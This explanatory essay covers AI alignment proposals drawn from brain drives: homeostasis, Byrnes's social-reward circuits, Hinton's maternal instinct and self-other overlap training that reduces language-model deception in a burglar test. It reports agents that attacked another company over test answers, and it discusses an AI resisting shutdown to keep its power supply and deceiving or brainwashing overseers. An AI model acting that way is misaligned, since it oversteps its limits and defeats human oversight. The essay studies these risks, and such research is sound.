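People's behaviour suggests the same thing. One person's hunger is easy to satisfy for a few hours, but people use nearly half of the world's habitable land for crops and livestock to secure future meals for billions.

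The Hugging Face incident may be an example in machines. Passing a test is a limited goal, since an agent gains nothing more from the test once it has passed. By METR's account, the agents already had answers that would have earned full marks, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about. They attacked another company largely because they were not sure the answers would count. Their reward in training was surely not homeostatic, so the incident isn't direct evidence about homeostatic agents, but it shows how far capable agents may go to remove a doubt about a modest goal.

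In a related proposal, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that if an AI has accidentally acquired a limited want that takes little to satisfy, developers should consider satisfying it. For instance, an AI that cares about its score has less reason to cheat if it will get a good score anyway. Satisfying such wants might have kept some agents off the message board, though perhaps not those that joined to help the others.

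Redwood Research acknowledges several drawbacks. A satisfied AI might not try as hard, and in some circumstances more ambitious bad goals might take over once the easily satisfied ones are met. The approach also doesn't protect people from an AI vastly more powerful than they are, because it could still take control to guarantee its supply of whatever it wants, as in the problem Bostrom raised.

### Should a powerful AI have needs?

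Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem deserve far more study for AI safety, but doubts that a powerful AI should have needs of its own. SlimeMoldTimeMold had proposed feedback control as a safe way to build advanced systems. Byrnes replies that people already build AIs that don't work tirelessly towards ambitious long-term goals, and will certainly continue to, but that other people will also build the dangerous kind that do. A design that is safe because its goals are limited doesn't protect against these more ambitious AIs.

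Giving an AI needs could also create new dangers. Animals evolved hunger because those that didn't eat died. An AI in a data centre doesn't have to find its own electricity, and a drive to keep its power supply steady would give it a reason to resist being switched off. By the formula above, its total reward depends on staying near the target at every future moment, so a long shutdown could be close to the worst possible outcome for it. If it responded to low power as mice respond to hunger, it would also become bolder.

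Zador's argument can survive this objection because the useful part of hunger is its lasting influence on a much more complicated learner. An AI's innate drive could be directed at something other than its own upkeep, such as the welfare of the people its actions affect. That drive would be much harder to build. Fat cells release a hormone that signals the body's energy reserves to the brain, but no hormone signals how someone else is doing, so an innate drive to care about other people must somehow attach to concepts that the brain has to learn.

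## The innate drives behind compassion and approval

Byrnes has been trying since 2019 to explain how evolution could have given brains such a drive. He trained as a physicist and is a research fellow at Astera, a non-profit where some of his colleagues are trying to build brain-like AI. In his main proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he looks for rules that are close to program code, simple enough for genes to specify, and consistent with everyday behaviour, evolution and anatomy. He hopes these rules will help programmers write a reward function that makes a brain-like AI care about people.

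### Fixed circuits and learned concepts

The main obstacle is the symbol grounding problem. Genes can wire up the hypothalamus before birth, but they can't specify which patterns of activity the cortex will later use to represent a colleague. Suppose Ben works for Zoe, the tyrannical boss in one of Byrnes's examples. Ben's idea of Zoe is a learned pattern, linked to other learned patterns for her office, her job and the Monday meeting. None of these patterns has a label that a hardwired circuit could use to identify it. Byrnes compares them to database entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823".

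Yet when someone tells Ben that Zoe was impressed by his report, his pulse quickens and he feels pleased. Hardwired circuits have somehow reacted to a fact about Zoe's opinions. They must respond to more than which part of the cortex is active, because news that Zoe was impressed by somebody else would activate the same areas without pleasing Ben.

### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes builds his answer from four ingredients, starting with innate detectors. The brainstem analyses some sensory data without help from the cortex, and can react to a scuttling spider or the smell of rotten food. Byrnes argues that it also has detectors for faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. When Zoe passes Ben's desk, these detectors switch on a signal in Ben's steering subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag. The detectors respond to rough shapes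 and movements, so at this stage the flag indicates only that somebody is there.

Newborn babies provide some evidence for such detectors, because they have had little time to learn what a face is. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues reported that babies less than an hour old turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one.

Ben also reacts when Zoe emails him, although he can't see her face or hear her voice. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small learned circuits that he places mostly in the amygdala and nearby areas. A predictor receives patterns from the cortex and learns to forecast an innate reaction. Whenever the reaction occurs, the predictor strengthens its response to the patterns that were active just before, regardless of what they mean. After enough encounters with Zoe, her name alone can set off the flag, because the predictor's output can trigger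 the reaction it forecasts. Rats learn to fear a tone in much the same way.

These predictors also let people feel rewards and punishments in response to beliefs alone. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a spider that has crawled out of sight. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, a person would soon learn to close their eyes around them. A predictor that responds to the idea of a nearby spider keeps the situation unpleasant until the person or the spider moves away.

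The ingredient Byrnes adds next is control over attention and learning. Suppose Ben is daydreaming about his holiday when Zoe walks in and his body tenses. A predictor that learned from this moment might connect tension with the holiday. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by turning Ben's eyes and his attention to Zoe, which pushes the holiday out of mind before the predictor learns. While Ben merely imagines or remembers something, the predictor still produces an output but learns little or nothing. Byrnes describes this arrangement in words and diagrams. As an equation, it is the usual prediction-error rule with one extra factor:

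$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,g\,(s - p)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted reaction, $s$ is the actual reaction, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a gate that attention opens (1) or closes (0).

So far Ben's brain can only predict how Zoe will make him feel, and the last ingredient is supposed to let it detect how she feels. Ben's cortex has used signals from his own body to learn models of bodily feelings such as tension, warmth and pain. Byrnes suggests that when the flag goes on, the steering subsystem cuts off Ben's attention to those signals for a fraction of a second. Meanwhile, the models settle into whatever state best fits the rest of his thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she is frowning at a budget, that state is stress. A predictor that has learned to recognise stress in Ben then responds, and because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the stress as Zoe's.

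Ben therefore needs at least two predictors for the same reaction. If Zoe arrives in an excellent mood with a pile of extra work, a predictor that uses what he sees will forecast stress, because her visits usually end badly for him. A predictor that uses his models of bodily feeling will register no stress, because Zoe seems to be enjoying herself.

The gate matters most in this last step. Suppose the second predictor outputs 0.8 when Zoe looks stressed, while Ben is calm, so $s = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and the gate open, each such moment would count as a mistake. The output would fall to 0.64, then to 0.51, and after ten moments to less than 0.1. Ben would have correctly learned that Zoe's stress isn't his own, but his brain would have lost its only signal of how she feels. Closing the gate keeps the output at 0.8.

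According to Byrnes, social instincts can respond directly only to other people's feelings. If Ben works out that Zoe can see a saxophone, his steering subsystem can't use the information, because it has innate signals for pain, arousal and pleasure but not for saxophones.

The proposal solves the grounding problem in theory, but the crucial event is very hard to observe. Byrnes warns that people don't notice such brief gaps in attention and overestimate how continuous their awareness is. Well-known experiments in which people miss large changes in a scene support this. But it also means that nobody can confirm or refute the theory by observing their own attention when a colleague walks in.

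### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

Once the steering subsystem can register that Zoe seems pleased or unhappy, it needs to turn this into a reward. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram. The simplest formula that matches it is

$$r = a \times f \times e$$

where $e$ is how good or bad Zoe seems to feel, $f$ is positive if she counts as a friend and negative if she counts as an enemy, and $a$ is the brief jump in arousal that she causes, which reflects how much is at stake in dealing with her.

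Suppose Zoe is upset, so $e = -0.5$, and she is important to Ben, so $a = 0.8$. If he sees her as a friend ($f = 1$), his reward is −0.4, and he has a reason to cheer her up. If she has just humiliated him and he sees her as an enemy ($f = -1$), his reward is +0.4, and he enjoys her misfortune. If the upset person is instead a friendly neighbour who matters less to him ($f = 1$, $a = 0.2$), his reward is only −0.1.

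Byrnes says much less about how the brain decides who is a friend. He suggests that we gradually come to see someone as more of a friend if good things tend to happen around them, for whatever reason, and that many other instincts probably contribute. A programmer would need a full account of this process, since it determines whether the AI wants someone to be happy or miserable.

The same circuit can by itself produce a wish to be liked. It responds most strongly when another person suddenly gets Ben's attention, for example by making eye contact, turning to face him or saying "hey". At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about Ben, so if Zoe looks pleased, she is probably pleased with him. After many such moments, Ben learns to want Zoe to be happy with him more than he wants her to be happy in general.

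This is the most attractive part of the theory because one mechanism explains two drives that seem different. It may also explain why their strength varies from person to person. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to a distant voice would get most of their practice when others are thinking about them, and would come to care more about approval than about other people's welfare. Byrnes predicts that this pattern will be more common in people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, but he had not checked.

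The theory also predicts that people will crave approval most from those whose reactions matter to them. Byrnes mentions his nine-year-old son, who constantly tried to impress his parents but cared very little that a four-year-old idolised him. This fits the theory, but it would also fit most other theories of status.

### Four kinds of social reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards according to whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about the person who gets the reward:

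| | Zoe is not thinking about Ben | Zoe is thinking about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben sees Zoe as a friend | Sympathy Reward: he wants her to be happy | Approval Reward: he wants her to like and admire him |
| Ben sees Zoe as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: he wants her to suffer | Provocation Reward: he wants to pick a fight with her |

One circuit produces rewards in all four of these groups of situations, so there is no separate "approval circuit" to look for. In Byrnes's terms, a desire is a learned concept that has become attractive because reward tends to follow it, so none of the four is quite the same as a desire. Ben's genes give him the drive, but he has to learn to want praise from Zoe at the Monday meeting.

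Approval Reward can also make Ben feel a small punishment when he just imagines how Zoe would react if she found him padding his expenses, because predictors respond to thoughts. Byrnes thinks this mechanism produces much of people's norm-following, avoidance of blame and pride in their own conduct. It can work even when Ben is sure nobody will find out, since a predictor may respond to the idea of discovery however unlikely he thinks it is.

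### What experiments have shown

Byrnes regards the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems as solid parts of the theory. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the brief simulations. He is least sure of the circuits for compassion, spite and approval, which matter most for alignment. He says they are "much more new and speculative, and are oversimplified at best".

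There is good evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives of some kind. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard described two groups of neurons in the preoptic area of the mouse hypothalamus. One became active when a mouse was alone, and the other when it rejoined its companions. The first group drove the search for company and the second produced the satisfaction of finding it, much as other cells do for hunger and fullness. Touch was essential, since mice that could see, hear and smell their neighbours through a divider but couldn't touch them still behaved as if they had been alone.

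David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has found circuits for mating and fighting. In 2021 Tomomi Karigo, Anderson and colleagues reported that stimulating certain preoptic neurons made male mice mount other mice while singing ultrasonically, as they do in courtship, and could turn an attack on another male into courtship. Stimulating neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus instead produced silent, aggressive mounting. Each area seemed to suppress the other. Byrnes expects roughly the same arrangement for friend and enemy, with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, but a switch between courtship and aggression is much more limited than a general judgement about who is on one's side.

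These findings support the claim that hardwired circuits can make company rewarding and switch an animal between friendly and hostile behaviour. They do not show that any animal's hypothalamus receives a reading of another animal's feelings. Dulac's mice needed touch, which the body senses directly, so the grounding problem didn't arise. Byrnes thinks that loneliness depends on a separate circuit from compassion.

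Byrnes cites experiments in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they were on friendly terms with them. He admits that something simpler than a simulation might explain this. A happy rat may squeak in a particular way, and other rats may find the sound innately rewarding. He also found no clear evidence that rodents make flexible plans to hurt rats they dislike, so rodents may lack the spiteful half of the circuit.

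Testing the theory in people looks even harder. One reader of *Social drives 1* raised awkward cases, such as compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that a person can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. The reader then suggested recording activity in people's cheek and brow muscles while they quickly alternated between thinking about a rival's good and bad qualities. If the theory is right, admiration and hostility should alternate and never occur together. Byrnes doubted that experiments of this kind were worth the time, because he could easily explain either result. For example, a friendly and an angry expression might overlap on the face even if the underlying neurons were active at different times.

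It also seemed to the reader that Byrnes was adding parts to the theory as he went along. Byrnes said he was well aware of the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, and that some of his replies were early brainstorming. He said he usually struggles to find even one hypothesis that fits everything known about brains, evolution and daily life, so he rarely has two to test against each other. He describes the difficulty fairly, but an experiment doesn't support a theory that could be adjusted to fit either result.

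Byrnes thinks anatomy is more promising. If researchers found the brainstem's face detector, they could trace its outputs and test each target as a candidate for the "conspecific" flag. He guesses that the flag is in the preoptic area, where Dulac's group found the neurons for social need. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would speed up the search, and he thinks one is possible within years.

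The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the NeuroAI roadmap, is Byrnes's most prominent supporter in the field. In a December 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he explained the theory at length and argued that the brain's reward functions may be a large part of what AI lacks. He also wants better maps of the brain's wiring, and Convergent Research, the organisation he leads, helped start a project to make such maps cheaper. His support shows that a specialist finds the theory plausible and worth testing, but it adds no new data.

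### A maternal instinct for machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made a related proposal that is much better known but much less detailed. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people will not be able to keep a more intelligent AI submissive and should instead give it something like a maternal instinct. He said a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to do this technically.

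In mice, at least, parental care has an identifiable circuit. Zheng Wu, Dulac and colleagues reported in 2014 that destroying a small group of preoptic neurons that produce galanin disrupted mothers' care of their pups. Virgin male mice usually ignore or attack pups, but activating the same neurons made them groom the pups instead.

A maternal instinct still needs a way to identify whom to care for. Evolution relied on cues that usually work but that other species can exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's gaping mouth and rapid calls resemble those of a whole brood of warblers. An AI with a maternal instinct would need to direct it at people, so Hinton's proposal runs into the problem that Byrnes is trying to solve. Byrnes doesn't think love needs a separate solution, because he expects its engineering to resemble that of Sympathy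 and Approval Reward.

Motherhood is also an uncomfortable model because the baby controls the mother only by getting a response when it cries, while she decides nearly everything else about its life. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A good mother wants her child to become independent, but an artificial mother might not copy that trait.

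### How the drives go wrong

The theory could help with alignment because, if it is right, compassion and respect for norms come from a circuit simple enough to copy. But spite and the desire for status would come from the same circuit, so a faithful copy would produce them too.

Spite looks like the easiest to remove, because a programmer could fix $f$ at a positive value so that the AI saw everyone as a friend. Byrnes likes this idea and doesn't think it would make the AI a pushover, since the AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But he thinks an AI that had never felt anger might fail to recognise it in others, because the brief simulations use predictors that have learned from the agent's own feelings. He suggests that the AI might need such emotions at a very low level, or only during training.

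Indifference is harder to prevent. When Zoe is upset, Ben's reward is −0.4. Suppose comforting her would solve the problem but take effort worth −0.1. Closing his door and thinking about something else would also stop the unpleasant feeling, without the effort. Sympathy Reward alone would therefore favor closing the door.

Byrnes lists other ways to escape the feeling. Ben could decide that Zoe is doing fine, that she doesn't matter, or that she is an enemy who deserves it. He could also stop seeing her as a person, which is how Byrnes explains dehumanisation. Each of these beliefs brings relief, so people have a motive to adopt it. For Byrnes, the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to other drives, including love and the involuntary attention that comes with anxiety, and partly to Approval Reward, since people like to think of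 themselves as compassionate. Copying Sympathy Reward alone could therefore produce an agent that is very good at ignoring others' suffering.

The detectors can also respond to the wrong things. Children worry about the feelings of teddy bears. Byrnes's example from AI is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes also speculates that until around 1000 BC, realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the Near East, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols. A powerful AI that made this kind of mistake could divert resources from people to the welfare of dolls.

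For an artificial system, Byrnes would build the detectors from existing face and speech recognition software and tune them to people. Adversarial examples can fool this software, as they can other classifiers. An agent with a strong motive to stop noticing suffering might look for such weaknesses in its own detectors. Anyone who can fake distress convincingly could also use the agent's sympathy to control it, as some people already do with their friends.

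Even with perfect detectors, a capable agent could satisfy the drive in ways nobody wants. Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel, so drugging them would work as well as helping them, and probably better. Byrnes accepts that the drive also gives people some motive to do this, as when Ben considers slipping an antidepressant into Zoe's coffee, and he thinks it played a part in the history of lobotomy. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops people, because Zoe would be furious and Ben would be ashamed. But a powerful enough agent could get around this by making people approve of whatever it does.

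### Would the two drives be enough?

Byrnes found the neuroscience relatively easy in 2024, but he wrote that applying it to alignment in 2025 felt like "laboriously wading through mud, waist deep". In 2026 he spent another four months studying what would happen if someone gave a powerful brain-like AI both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. By July he had the outline of an answer, which he considers preliminary and in need of criticism.

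Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward alone to produce an agent that ruthlessly pursues bliss, for instance by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI proud to be honest, follow norms and respect what people want. The result would depend on the balance between the two. Sympathy Reward would do nothing if it were vanishingly weak and override everything else if it were overwhelmingly strong, so Byrnes reasons that some range in between should work. That doesn't follow, because the range in which sympathy does some good might overlap with the range in which it does serious harm. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't airtight, and he doesn't know where the right setting would be.

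Byrnes wavered on whether Approval Reward would still work in an AI much more powerful than people. People's good behaviour may depend on the chance, however small, of getting caught. An AI that could deceive people with no chance of getting caught might have nothing to hold it back, and one that simply wanted admiration could brainwash people into giving it. But people often act on pride when nobody is watching. Some try to live up to the standards of a fictional character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. Byrnes concludes that such motives can withstand extreme power, but only if they develop in the right way.

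His attempt to describe the right way shows how delicate it would be. Suppose the AI seeks the approval of a supervisor, Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh will approve whenever the AI *seems* honest, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest because it immediately affects his reaction. The AI may therefore learn to lie well. Byrnes would rather start with an innate dislike of confusion and an innate pleasure in understanding. An AI with these feelings might admire people who find things out and explain them clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He thinks something like this happened to him, and recognises that this may be partly why he likes the idea.

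The step from enjoying understanding to taking pride in honesty relies on a mechanism he has not worked out. The step also may not be reliable, since many people who love to understand things are willing to mislead others about them.

He currently favours an AI that would think hard about the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it concluded, even if they didn't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail, but prefers it because every other plan he can think of seems worse. He is pessimistic partly because he imagines using it in an emergency, when one group has brain-like AI and others are close behind. People might not believe the AI's warnings, or might not act on them in time.

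### From diagrams to code

Even a limited trial of the idea would need several parts, of which only the detectors exist so far. The AI would also need concepts for human emotions that the reward function could read, which brings back the symbol grounding problem in software. Unlike evolution, engineers can inspect the system after it has learned something. Byrnes leans towards using interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, to find the AI's concept of distress and attach a reward to it. He thinks this would work better with a thorough model of human emotions and moods, but doesn't know how to get one soon.

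Whoever attached the label would then have to decide whether to keep updating it. If the AI keeps learning from a signal that marks some outcomes as good, it may come to want whatever triggers the signal, including ways to trigger it without a good outcome. If the updates stop, what the AI wants will depend on early lessons that may not suit later situations. Byrnes hasn't found a way around this choice, and points out that human values have the same problem as the world changes.

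The learner itself is still missing, because the reward function is meant for a brain-like AI and not a language model. For now, the social circuit consists of diagrams with several unexplained inputs, above all the friend–enemy value. An engineer could easily program the formula $r = a \times f \times e$, but could not obtain any of its three terms from the thoughts of a system that learns about people from scratch.

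Byrnes's next step is to study differences in human personality. If people differ partly because their innate drives vary in strength, those differences could show what happens when one drive is stronger and another weaker. That would help with the question of how to balance the drives, at least within the range found in humans.

Byrnes begins his review of the year, published on 4 December 2026, with the threat he has worked on since 2019, when he was a hobby blogger. He introduces it with a joke adapted from the television comedy *The Good Place*, replacing the mythical animals with measures that would reliably reduce the risk from AI.

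## Overlap between representations of self and other

Byrnes attributes compassion to dedicated brain circuits that turn a reading of someone else's feelings into a reward. Some researchers think such circuits may not be necessary, because other people's pain may already be unpleasant if the brain represents it in much the same way as its own. If so, an AI that represented itself and others similarly might be less inclined to deceive or harm them.

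### Pain felt and pain observed

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women's brains while either the woman or her partner received a painful electric shock. Part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active in both cases, as did the anterior insula, a part of the cortex that helps represent the state of the body. *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex* describes one explanation, in which the brain maps the sight of someone in pain onto the observer's own bodily sensations, and the anterior insula then produces a simulated feeling that influences other regions.

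Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) tested whether this overlap is related to behaviour. They compared about 25 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with a similar number who had not. Each person experienced pain and also watched a stranger experience it. In the left anterior insula, activity in the two situations overlapped more in donors than in non-donors, both during the pain and during the anxious wait for it. Katherine O'Connell and colleagues later compared finer patterns of activity in the same scans, and again found that donors' brains responded more similarly to their own pain and a stranger's (*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, 2019).

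The reanalysis used the same volunteers, so it isn't independent confirmation. The scans also can't show that overlap leads people to donate a kidney, because the donors were scanned after donating.

*Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from individual neurons, some of which responded both when a laser hurt the rat and when it watched another rat receive shocks to its feet. Most of these neurons didn't respond to a sound the rat had learned to fear, so they were not simply signalling danger. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from this activity could also estimate the strength of the rat's own pain. When the researchers deactivated the anterior cingulate cortex, rats froze less while watching another rat suffer, but still froze at the frightening sound.

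### What shared activity shows

A brain scanner measures the combined activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, so an area that responds to both one's own pain and other people's could contain separate groups of neurons for each. The rat recordings avoid this problem because they come from single cells. In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues reported that one pattern of brain activity tracked people's own pain and another tracked their response to pictures of injuries, but neither pattern tracked both. But Markus Rütgen and colleagues found in 2015 that a placebo painkiller reduced both the pain people felt and their empathy for other people's pain, which suggests that the two share some mechanisms.

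A cell that responds to both an animal's own pain and another's may have little to do with concern. When a rat freezes as its neighbour gets a shock, fear seems to spread from one to the other, which researchers call emotional contagion. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* argues that this isn't just copying, because observers don't imitate the jumping that shocks cause, and the two animals don't freeze at the same moments.

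*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer's definition of empathy, which distinguishes it from contagion. An empathic person shares another's feeling because they have observed it, and knows that the other person is its source. In contagion, the observer shares the feeling without knowing where it came from. According to *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation*, people whose sense of self overlaps too much with a sufferer's can become absorbed in their own distress and withdraw. A young child who sees someone crying may climb into a parent's lap for comfort. Several studies have found that children who recognise themselves in a mirror are more likely to help later.

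*Empathic concern drives costly altruism* describes an experiment in which people could pay to reduce a stranger's pain. It attributes their help mainly to concern for the stranger rather than a wish to relieve their own discomfort. So the amount of overlap between self and other may matter less than whether it leads to concern or discomfort.

### Training a language model for overlap

Overlap still attracts engineers because they can measure it in a neural network and change it. In July 2024 the software company AE Studio proposed increasing it as an alignment method in a post, *Self-Other Overlap*. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues then tested the method on language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They expected that it would be harder for a model to deceive others if it represented them more as it represents itself. They also cited the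 kidney donors, and people with psychopathic traits, who show less overlap in response to pain and are more likely to deceive.

The training works like this:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob.
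2. They run the model on both prompts and record the activations, which are the numbers that one chosen layer passes on.
3. They calculate the average squared difference between the two sets of activations.
4. They adjust the model slightly to reduce this difference, then repeat the process with other items.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

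where $d$ is the number of activations. If a layer had only three and they were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for the model and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for Bob, the loss would be $(0.64 + 0 + 0.04)/3 \approx 0.23$. Training never tells the model which room to recommend, so any change in its answers is a side effect of making the activations more alike.

In the main test, the prompt describes a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. The model and Bob, a burglar, both want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks where it is, and the researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model points him to the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 examples. They also tried seven variations that changed the name, the wording of the goal or the wording of the question, and two new stories, one about a competitive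 treasure hunt and one about finding a key to escape from a building.

| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in the burglar test, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Same test, with an instruction to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Same test, after overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Average of the seven variations, before and after | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
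| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape story, before and after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

These are large reductions with little loss of ability, and in the two larger models they carried over to stories not used in training. Training all three models took only about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. In Mistral, however, training had little effect on the treasure hunt. Mistral's rate before training also depended heavily on details, rising from 73.6% to 86.4% when the name Bob was changed to Oliver. The NeurIPS abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

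### Honesty or a change of habit?

The training pairs suggest a simple explanation for these results. A model whose goal is to have an object would recommend to itself the room that contains it. If training makes the model handle a recommendation to Bob in the same way, it will name the same room, which is also the honest answer. The burglar test can't distinguish this from a general tendency towards honesty, because Bob and the model have the same goal. A better test would have Bob ask for something irrelevant to the model's goal.

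Carauleanu and colleagues also did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, so it's hard to say how much the overlap matters. The only alternative they tested was an instruction to be honest, which had no effect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, and that a model may learn a simple reflex instead of a strategy.

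Carauleanu and colleagues can reply that their method acts on a model's internal activity rather than its answers. That difference is real, but the internal evidence is mixed. Across one type of layer, the average distance between representations of self and other fell in Mistral and CalmeRys but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma. The researchers then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.67. This second result is weaker evidence because they chose the measure after the first showed no change.

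The prompt also supplies the motive for deception, since it tells the model that it wants to steal the object and keep others from stealing it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested models on ordinary prompts without such a motive. Most still showed deceptive tendencies, which grew as the tasks became harder. Carauleanu and colleagues did not test their method on this kind of deception, or on models that conceal a harmful goal for a long time, which they list as future work.

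All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication on these or newer models. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call the approach "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on finding where a model represents itself and others. That may be hard, since *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for an internal mark that sets a model's own messages apart and found one in only 13 of 25 models.

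Kuhn and colleagues propose that an agent should use its own decision-making as a template for recognising other agents. A program that had learned to collect food in a small grid watched another agent head for one edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random. Despite the decoy, the program learned to imitate the purposeful agent and performed almost as well as that agent did. So far the program can only infer another agent's goal, and giving it a reason to help is a later step. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports that small networks can, under suitable conditions, develop shared responses to their own and others' situations, but any effect on ethical behaviour is still a proposal.

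### When overlap means ignoring the other

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried their method on reinforcement learning. Two simulated agents, blue and red, earn reward for approaching a target. Only blue has information about which of two landmarks is the real target, so red follows blue and gets trapped if it reaches the wrong landmark. The researchers trained one blue agent with an extra reward for luring red to the wrong landmark, and another without it.

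They then continued training the deceptive agent with a loss that included overlap:

$$L = \text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}})$$

MSE is the average squared difference. $A_{\text{self}}$ is blue's internal activity when red is out of sight, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is its activity on the same observation with red added nearby. The second term keeps blue's movements $v$ close to the original agent's so that it doesn't lose its skills. After 10,000 rounds, blue behaved much more like the honest agent, even though it could still earn the reward for deception. Overlap also separated honest from deceptive agents perfectly when the researchers averaged it over at least 500 rounds.

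This result looks less impressive given that high overlap here means blue's internal activity hardly changes when red appears. An agent that ignores red can neither lure red nor help it. The honest agent had no reason to pay attention to red, so we would expect its overlap to be higher, and its "honest" behaviour in this experiment may have been indifference.

### Sharing another agent's needs

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man give an agent a direct stake in another's welfare. Their agents earn homeostatic rewards, which depend on their energy levels. The simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it.

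One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The simulation ends if either agent goes ten steps with low energy.

The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One had no information about the Partner and no stake in its energy. Another could see the Partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. A third couldn't see it, but its own drive rose when the Partner's energy was low, which they call affective empathy. The last had both. For the versions with affective empathy, the total drive was

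$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

In this simulation, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food reduces the Possessor's total drive by $0.5 \times 2.94 = 1.47$, but it also carries a 10% risk of low energy, which adds 0.29 on average. Sharing therefore lowers the Possessor's drive by about 1.18 overall, while eating doesn't lower it at all. Without the coupling, sharing would only raise its drive, by 0.29 on average. If both agents are low on energy, eating lowers the Possessor's drive by 2.94 and sharing lowers it by 1.47, so even a coupled Possessor feeds itself first.

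Only the simulated agents with affective empathy learned to share reliably and keep both agents going. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy gave it food very often, whether or not it was hungry, while those that could gave food more selectively, when the Partner needed it.

The main result follows almost directly from the reward function, because an agent that gains nothing from feeding its partner has no reason to do it. The result is useful as a clear demonstration that perceiving a need and caring about it are separate parts of a design. A torturer, for example, can be very good at perceiving what a victim feels without wanting to relieve it. But the result provides little evidence about which design brains use.

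In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Instead, a fixed function converted each agent's energy into five numbers that the other could see, like a facial expression. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to infer the Partner's. In a version where the Possessor had to carry food along a row of squares, pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when it had only cognitive empathy, about 2,150 with affective empathy, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both.

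The method worked because both agents expressed the same states in exactly the same way. An AI has no hunger or pain of its own, so it would have to learn what human faces mean some other way. The simulated agents also could not escape the coupling, whereas people can stop thinking about a suffering friend.

### Losing track of who is who

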